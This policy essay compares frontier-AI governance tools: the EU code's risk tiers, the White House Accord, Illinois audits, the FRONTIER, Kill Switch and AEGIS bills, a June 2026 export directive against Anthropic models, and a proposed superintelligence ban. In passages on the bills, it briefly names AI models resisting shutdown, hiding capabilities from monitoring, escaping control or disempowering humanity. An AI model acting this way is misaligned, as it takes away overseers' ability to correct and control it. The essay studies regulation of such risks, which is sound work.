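Each signatory to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) writes a framework that explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and based on capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will reach the next tier.

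Suppose a company's third cyber tier covers models that can find new vulnerabilities in well-defended networks, and the company decides that this tier is acceptable only if it vets its customers. Its new model scores just below the tier. The code requires a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation, so the company should probably treat the tier as reached. It is not allowed to release the model until the vetting is in place.

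A signatory to the code may generally proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. On paper, this is one of the strictest limits on capability in use today, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead. Anthropic has signed the code, although its own policy no longer promises full safeguards regardless of what competitors do. But each signatory judges its own risks, so a company that wants to proceed can do so by deciding that the risk is acceptable.

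CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defends this arrangement by arguing that companies must fix their tiers in advance, so they can't adjust them when deciding whether to release a model. The timing rules mostly support this. A signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and many companies will have to notify before training starts. However, signatories may update their frameworks later if they record what they changed and why, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. CSET's argument therefore holds only if the AI Office reads the changes and objects to any made to suit a release.

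The code also has large exceptions. A signatory doesn't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This is sensible because a thief would gain little, but the best open models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones, so the duty may not last long for any given model. A signatory can also skip outside evaluation, and some other duties, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Models released before the code was published can serve as references even if they never went through its risk assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

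Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, but the Act still applies to Meta, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement that is not backed by statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

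Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the Accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, for instance to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements.

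The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the internal team, the external auditor and an announcement of how each company will put its controls in place as due by 31 December 2026. The auditors are supposed to check minimum standards for those controls, but the standards are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The board committees will also aim to meet by 31 January.

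Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Unless the companies agree on a method, six auditors could apply six different tests, and nobody could compare the results. This freedom may be why Meta was willing to sign the Accord but not the EU code, which prescribes much more.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois has gone further than the federal government by requiring every large frontier developer to undergo an annual independent third-party audit from 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

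Under the conditions set out in Mondaq (2026), auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for a copy of the report. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to the engrossed text in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

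The same text lets developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead if the agency designates one. That rule would have to require independent audits and incident reporting at least roughly as strict as the state's. The Accord could hardly qualify because it imposes no requirements.

### Whether standards keep up better than statutes

The main argument for standards is that experts can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a law. The harmonised standards have not supported this argument so far. CEN and CENELEC took 38 months from the Commission's request to finish one standard, while the Omnibus became law less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, since changing a date is far easier than writing technical requirements, and a second edition should take less time than the first. Still, the record is discouraging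 for anyone who expects the committee to keep pace with frontier models.

The code of practice is better evidence. It took nine months to draft, which is quick for such a detailed document, probably because a small group of appointed experts led the work and didn't need national delegations to agree. Some of its provisions also stay current without a new edition. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice, and they must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. If researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, signatories must adopt it or something as good. The compute threshold in the Act, by contrast, stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it.

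A phrase like "state of the art" is easier to dispute than a numerical threshold. A regulator would have to prove that a company's tests were below the state of the art, and the company will usually know more about the field than the regulator.

### Companies writing their own rules

The second argument for standards is the shortage of expertise outside AI developers. Few legislators could write a good test of a model's hacking ability, and many of the people with that skill work for the developers. This shortage is also the reason to worry about who writes the standards.

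Representatives of large and small businesses, research, consumer groups and charities from more than 20 countries take part in JTC 21. The committee's work has been hard for outsiders to follow. According to the AI Standards Hub, before the first drafts went out for public comment, people who wanted a clear picture needed access to committee meetings or had to piece together minutes and draft work programmes. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked into a complaint about the process. The complainant had questioned the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts on the committee.

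There is some evidence that companies' influence over the standards is limited. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's AI Office also takes part in the working groups and assesses whether the drafts meet its request. If companies weakened a standard, the Commission could refuse to cite it, and it would have no legal effect. That is a real safeguard, but refusing becomes harder when the standard is already late and companies are waiting for it.

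The Accord has no comparable safeguard. The companies will meet to set the standards, with no duty to include anyone else and no official who can reject the result. The administration would presumably argue that companies can start immediately and that the Accord allows the measures to be made law later. If that happened, legislators would start from a text that the regulated companies wrote.

### Checking procedures instead of models

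CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. An organisation can do all of this well and still build a dangerous system. The standard's requirements for a CV-sorting tool are also the same whether it runs on a small model or on the most capable one in the world.

Procedural requirements are reasonable for high-risk systems, where the danger is that a system wrongly rejects a job applicant or misjudges a borrower. Careful records make such errors easier to find and correct. Procedural requirements also go out of date more slowly than capability tests, on which models soon reach near-maximum scores.

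The same approach is less convincing for frontier models. FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that the Illinois audit verifies compliance with the developer's own safety framework. Such an audit can still be valuable for catching companies that don't do what they promised, but it can't make up for a weak framework. An auditor could confirm that the company ran its tests properly and reported them honestly, even if the framework set its cut-offs too high or didn't account for repeated attempts.

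The EU code requires signatories to test the model itself and to try at least as hard to bring out its abilities as the people who might misuse it would. Their evaluators must have adequate access to the model, which can include versions with few or no safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The company must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's output from each relevant test, so that officials can check the outputs as well as the scores. The results still feed into tiers that the company chose, but officials would at least have the evidence to say that a tier was badly defined.

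### Auditors and the companies they audit

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor and can presumably replace one that is too critical. The Illinois ban on financial interests should stop an auditor from owning shares in a developer, but it can hardly cover the audit fee, because then no audit could take place. An auditor that earns much of its income from one developer could therefore still be reluctant to fail it.

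Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they audit also pay them. That system works tolerably well because accountants have detailed common standards, professional bodies that can expel them, and investors who sue when accounts turn out to be false. AI auditing has little of this yet. The Illinois law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but there is no settled set of standards for frontier models. The profession has just over a year to agree on one before the audit requirement starts.

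Even an unpaid evaluator like METR depends on the company for access. The EU code partly addresses this. Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. They choose the evaluators, but must publish their selection criteria.

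The protection is weaker before a release. A signatory must have outsiders evaluate the model, but if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days, it may go ahead without them. It then only has to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The drafters allowed this because few organisations can do such work, and under a strict requirement a shortage of evaluators could block every release. However, a company that doesn't want outside evaluators could write a call that few of them can answer.

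Publication is another check on auditors, because a careless audit is easier to spot if other experts can read it. Illinois largely gives up this check by exempting the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers from its freedom of information law, so the public will see only the summary. Some secrecy is necessary, because a full report could describe security weaknesses or ways around a model's safeguards. But even state officials can read the full report only if they request it, which the law doesn't require them to do.

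## Licences and government orders to withhold a model

Auditors can report that a model is dangerous, but only someone with legal authority can keep it off the market. A government can require developers to get a licence in advance, or it can let them proceed and keep the power to order them to stop. The United States has no general licence for training or releasing AI models. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off for nearly three weeks.

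The choice between licences and orders matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. A licence applicant has to show that its model is safe enough, while a government issuing an order has to show that the model is dangerous. Tests often can't settle the question, as METR's wide range for Claude Mythos Preview showed. This would tend to keep a model off the market under a licensing requirement, but leave it on the market if the government only has the power to issue orders.

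### What a licensing system has to specify

A licensing law has to specify which act needs permission. If developers need a licence to train a model, officials can prevent a dangerous one from being built, but they have to rely on forecasts. Requiring a licence only for release lets officials test the finished model, though the company may already be using it internally by then. The type of release also matters, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

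The law must also specify what evidence the developer hands over and who produces it. Officials who receive only the developer's results depend on the developer's choice of tests. To run their own tests, they need access to the model, a lot of computing power and skilled staff.

The *decision-maker* could be an agency or a court. An agency can act quickly and build expertise, but it answers to a president who may have favourites among the companies. A judge is more independent but knows less about AI and needs time to hear both sides.

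The *standard of proof* can determine which model is withheld. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, and another has a 60% chance of helping someone kill 60. Expected deaths are 1,000 for the first (0.01 × 100,000) and 36 for the second (0.6 × 60). A rule that blocks a model only when serious harm is more likely than not would stop the second and allow the first, despite the first's higher expected deaths. A rule based on expected harm would avoid this, but applying it requires estimating the 1%, which nobody can currently do with much confidence.

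A review deadline needs a default outcome for when officials miss it. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if silence counts as permission, and block harmless ones if it counts as refusal. The deadline's length also matters because open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so a 90-day review would use up roughly three-quarters of a leading developer's advantage.

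Finally, the law has to provide for an appeal and specify whether the model stays off the market in the meantime and whether the company may see the evidence against it. If the model is withheld during an appeal that takes a year, it will be outdated by the time the developer wins and can sell it.

### US proposals since 2023

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's two leaders, published a framework that included licensing by an independent body. Neither idea became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to submit reports but not to get permission, and the permit scheme in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 remained a proposal.

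Most of the later bills have shifted from advance permission to a power to stop a model that is already in use or close to it. Four are compared below. The details of the last, Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, come from press reports and commentary on a leaked text.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can stop | Release by a developer that hasn't taken part in testing | Development, release or internal use | Operation of a system after an incident | Development, release or internal use |
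| Evidence | Government tests | Written finding by the Commerce Secretary | An incident that has already happened | Commerce's case to a judge, with an outside evaluator's assessment |
| Who decides | Energy Department runs the tests, but nobody grades them | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Standard | None | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or loss of control | Same figures as FRONTIER |
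| Time limits | None for completing tests | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None on the order itself | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| Appeal | None in the bill | Hearing, then federal court | Petition within 48 hours, then federal appeals court | The decision is already a court's |

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: a test without a pass mark

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and supply whatever the department needed, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that didn't comply would be barred from releasing its system and fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

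Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes the bill as requiring testing and approval before deployment. It quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

Under the bill, however, nobody can refuse a model because it did badly on a test. A developer could cooperate fully, learn that its model was good at designing weapons, and lawfully release it the next day. But the bill also doesn't define what taking part involves or set a deadline for finishing a test, so officials could probably delay a release by keeping the test open. Ball's worry is reasonable, but the delay would come from vague drafting, not from a safety standard.

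The bill makes more sense as a way to gather evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill largely because it would create an institution to keep the government informed about a fast-changing field.

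### The FRONTIER Act: licensed auditors and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

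The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license auditors rather than models. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether it follows its own framework, which is all the Illinois audit covers, and whether its safeguards are adequate. The auditor would report at least every six months, and within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could revoke the licence of an auditor whose methods became obsolete.

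The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, first through a provisional order and then through a final one. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary judgement, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it did so on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order. A final order made on 10 April would lapse on 9 July, and the Secretary could renew it for another 90 days only after making a new finding on current facts.

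At the hearing, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" and let the developer see the information behind the order. A court may overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, which is a fairly deferential test. Anyone who violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under the bill's evidence rules, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" relevant to the finding. A Secretary who never published any could skip the assessment. The bill also sets no threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and either of the two models in the example above might qualify.

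FRONTIER deals with distillation more directly than the laws now in force. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so an unrelated company that had copied the model's abilities would not have to comply.

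The bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations has a similar problem. Officials would have to review it every two years and take algorithmic efficiency into account, but they could only raise it, even though efficiency gains are the main argument for lowering it.

*Congress moves at tech pace* makes the different criticism that the government would learn about incidents early but could act only on very large ones. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if no harm resulted, while an emergency order requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The order can be issued before the harm occurs, which softens the criticism. But if a model escaped and did a few million dollars' worth of damage, officials would still have to argue that something much worse was imminent.

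### The AI Kill Switch Act: an order after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill on the same day as FRONTIER, soon after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The bill would require companies to build ways to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down entirely.

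The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps once a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. Its harm thresholds are far lower than FRONTIER's, at 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from behaviour nobody intended. An incident can also qualify without any harm if a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides a capability from monitoring, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. That last criterion is very broad, because AI agents fairly often do things nobody asked for. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, but the bill leaves the Secretary to judge what that means.

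The order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the petition counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the model stays restricted while it waits. Defying an order can cost up to $20 million a day.

Officials could use this power only after an incident, so a model's alarmingly good test results wouldn't be enough. The bill also covers only companies that make the technology available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a model its developer has never offered to anyone appears to be exempt.

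The system must also have used computing power that would cost more than $100 million on the cloud market. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, it would buy about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026, and the threshold in operations would keep rising automatically. However, Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year and could correct for this.

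### Anthropic's draft: ask a judge

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as FRONTIER. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

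The draft follows Anthropic's policy framework from June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework covers developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue. Such a company is exempt from the heavier duties in the state laws, and would be exempt from those in FRONTIER, which apply only to companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test.

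Critics focused on how hard it would be to stop a model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions, including one from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. On Calvin's reading, Commerce would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to Commerce's judgement. The judge would also have to weigh the harm of a suspension to the developer, but the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that the law would leave the public less protected than it is now, partly because the draft seems to stop states from enforcing their own suspensions.

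Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. Bullock objected that auditors would need no government licence, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. But Bullock gave the best reason for weakening the shutdown power, which is that a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse it.

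Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He compared the procedure to the emergency powers in occupational safety law, under which officials ask a court to stop an imminent danger. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and said the casualty and damage figures came from California law. Mowshowitz replied that an unsafe workplace is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent, so the government should be able to take the model down first and argue afterwards.

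In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, even without hearing the other side. If the draft let a judge do this on modest evidence and required strong evidence only to keep the order in place, it would provide most of the speed Mowshowitz wants and most of the protection Anthropic wants.

A fifth bill may pass before the other four. Semafor reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill on catastrophic risks, and that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

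### The June 2026 order

The administration had just rejected licensing when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. In late May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI security a few hours before the ceremony, saying that such an order "gets in the way" of leading China. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he signed a weaker version on 2 June. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), that version shortened the government's early access to certain models from 90 days before release to 30, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

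Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department told the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5.

A US official confirmed that the department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but its contents are known mainly from Anthropic. The company's statement, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), describes a ban covering foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic also said that the government had given no specific details of its security concern.

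The directive didn't order a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell who was a foreign national. An internet address can suggest a user's country but not their citizenship, and a single business account might be shared by employees of many nationalities. Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

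The reasons for the directive are much less certain. Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Reddie, a researcher at Amazon found it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, who feared that criminals could use the model for cyberattacks. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes it as a jailbreak of Mythos instead. At least one security researcher who had seen the work told reporters that it was defensive research, not a jailbreak. A single source also reported that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern.

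The next firm evidence is a letter of 26 June from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Reddie quotes. Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The company would no longer need a licence to give access to named organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. In the passages Reddie quotes, Lutnick doesn't identify the safeguards or mention Fable 5. But the passages show that the restriction had worked as a licence requirement, ten days after the president signed an order ruling one out.

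The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

### Is running a model remotely an export?

Export rules have covered software and technical data for decades. They assume that an identifiable item passes from one party to another. Such an item is hard to find when someone in Paris queries a model running in Virginia, because the weights never leave the United States. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself.

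How far the government's power extends depends on what the controlled item is. If it is the file of weights, there is no export in the Paris example. If it is technical information, there is an export only when the model's answer contains information that the rules control, and most answers don't. If it is the capability, every use by a foreign national is an export, even a request for a recipe. A ban on all access by foreign nationals fits comfortably with only the last reading.

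The directive apparently also relied on the "deemed export" rule, which Lutnick's letter mentions explicitly. Under this rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it. The rule is reasonable for an engineer who hands over chip designs, because the recipient can take the knowledge home. But users of a hosted model get only its answers, not the model itself, and Anthropic can cut them off at any time.

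The government can reasonably argue that an export rule that ignored remote access would fail to achieve much of its purpose. If a foreign intelligence service can use a model to break into computers, the harm to the victims is much the same wherever the weights are stored. The service could also train a copy on the model's answers, which would be a transfer of technology in any ordinary sense.

Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions, because nobody can contain a model after publication. The government could therefore restrict a model that its developer monitors and can switch off, while leaving a similar one that anybody can download unrestricted. If access counts as an export, every developer may also have to check its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies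 to consider such checks now. No court ruled on any of this before the controls ended, so the government can make the same claim again.

### Contesting an order that nobody has published

To challenge an order, a company needs to know what the government believes the company did wrong. Anthropic said the government hadn't told it in any detail. Other developers were worse off because they couldn't read the letter, so they couldn't tell how to avoid receiving one. Hoefer warns that a series of such private decisions can become a rule that nobody proposed and the public never had a chance to comment on.

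Challenging the export controls in court would have been difficult. Companies normally contest arbitrary decisions by federal agencies under the general statute on judicial review, but Congress exempted decisions made under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from it. A company can still argue on the narrower grounds that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers. There was also little time to sue, because the controls lasted only 18 days. For comparison, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, and a court had struck down the resulting blacklisting by early September, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

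Shortly before the directive, Anthropic had asked for a power to block dangerous models. It objected to the method, and wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

FRONTIER would supply part of that process. The company would receive the preliminary basis for an order in writing, could request a hearing, and would see the information the Secretary relied on. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days. But until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. An 18-day suspension like the one in June would fit within the provisional stage. If the Secretary let the order lapse, the company would never get an ordinary court review, and the bill wouldn't require anyone to publish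 the order. This gap looks like a mistake worth fixing, since a six-week suspension might be enough for a president who wanted to punish a company.

FRONTIER would also be the only lawful way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to ban directives like June's unless the official cites another ground. The Commerce Department cited national security in June, and a court would have to decide whether that was different from citing an imminent catastrophic risk. AEGIS raises a similar question because, according to press reports, it bars every other agency from suspending a model, yet Cimino says it doesn't replace export controls.

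### When rivals offer the same ability

Anthropic argued that other companies' models could already do what had alarmed the government, and that the reported technique affected models that had been on sale for months. A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to officials urging them to reverse the order. The order cut off every legitimate customer of Fable 5, and if Anthropic was right, it did little to stop attackers, who could quickly switch to another model.

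Hoefer distinguishes two theories of control. On the *incremental-risk* view, officials should restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing models don't. On the *capability-based* view, a dangerous ability is reason enough to restrict a model, even if other models have it. The incremental-risk view would keep restrictions rare, but it has a serious weakness, because every developer can cite the others' models in its defence. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, none adds much risk on its own, and officials could never act against any of them.

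The capability-based view avoids this problem only if officials apply it to all five. Restricting one company's model while its rivals stay on sale combines the disadvantages of both approaches. It may still be justified for a few days after officials learn of a flaw, while they don't know how far it extends. After that, they should widen the restriction or drop it.

The incremental test also takes more expertise to apply, because officials have to know what models all over the world can do. Hoefer suspects that agencies will drift towards the capability test because it is easier to administer. The government does have some of the expertise, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the main developers. But officials have not published a standard that connects those test results to any particular restriction.

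FRONTIER only partly supports the incremental view. One clause supports it by covering help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". Another excludes information that the public can get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend itself by pointing to a textbook but, under the second clause, not to a competitor's chatbot. This seems a sensible compromise because it stops developers from using each other's models as an excuse, though a court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

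### The arguments over licensing

Supporters of licensing want officials to act before anyone is hurt. None of the emergency powers would help much with a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, and the Kill Switch Act can be used only after an incident. Hoefer, who doesn't advocate licensing, similarly argues that a government can't take back a capability after it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

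Supporters also want the public to have a say in whether a model is released. At present, a developer's own staff largely decide whether its model is safe enough, under a framework the company can rewrite. A licensing authority would have to answer to elected officials and could apply the same standard to everyone. The June directive had neither advantage, because officials applied an unpublished standard to one company.

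*Delay* is the most obvious drawback. Reason argues that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would take time and resources that American companies need to stay ahead. The harm depends on the deadline and on who else has to wait. If every American developer faced the same 30-day review, none would fall behind another, but foreign competitors could keep releasing models. A delay also holds back useful work, including security researchers' efforts to fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

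Licensing could also *entrench incumbents*, the same objection that Sacks raised to a low compute threshold. The current US bills partly address this. FRONTIER's heaviest duties begin at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, and only a few of the biggest developers can be near that figure. A licence that covered everyone above 10²⁵ operations would carry a greater risk. Large developers can also gain by helping to write the rules, and Anthropic would be one of the companies regulated by its own draft.

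The fear of *arbitrary use* is harder to dismiss after June. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic at the Pentagon when it restricted the company's newest models. The directive may have been retaliation, but a warning from another large technology company was also a plausible reason to act quickly. Because the letter was unpublished and the facts were disputed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the emergency was real or a pretext. An official with this power could also make a company change its plans just by privately threatening to use it.

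The June case also weakens the argument that it is safer for the government to have no formal power to withhold a model. Officials had no AI licensing law, so they used another statute. Mowshowitz, who has many complaints about the current bills, still concludes that because the government can already take a model down, it should do so through a procedure that a company can quickly challenge.

Requiring permission in advance is easiest to justify when a later order would come too late, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. An emergency order can still work after the release of a hosted model, so a general licence is harder to justify. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats both kinds of release alike. A narrower law could require permission only before a developer publishes the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and rely on emergency orders for other releases. Developers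 of open models would object, with some justification, that they would carry most of the burden. The law also would not stop a foreign company from publishing similar weights abroad.

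## Bans on superintelligence and ceilings on training

A developer can satisfy a licensing law by showing that its model is safe enough, but a ceiling prohibits any model that exceeds it, regardless of the developer's evidence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set two ceilings, a permanent one defined by what a system can do and a temporary one defined by training compute.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, as HK01 reported, and Representative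 Yassamin Ansari, one of the House sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the agenda when the new Congress meets. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill then, and President Trump could veto it.

### The definition of superintelligence

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including overthrowing the federal government, according to the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

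The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, initially proposed a broader ban. Their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which would have included a model that only matched human performance.

Even the narrower version leaves a lot open. "Human" performance could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, which are very different standards. The result also depends on how officials count the domains. Suppose they list ten, and a model beats people in five, including mathematics. The model is legal, because five out of ten isn't most. If officials then split mathematics into algebra and geometry, and the model beats people in both, the same model wins six out of eleven and becomes illegal.

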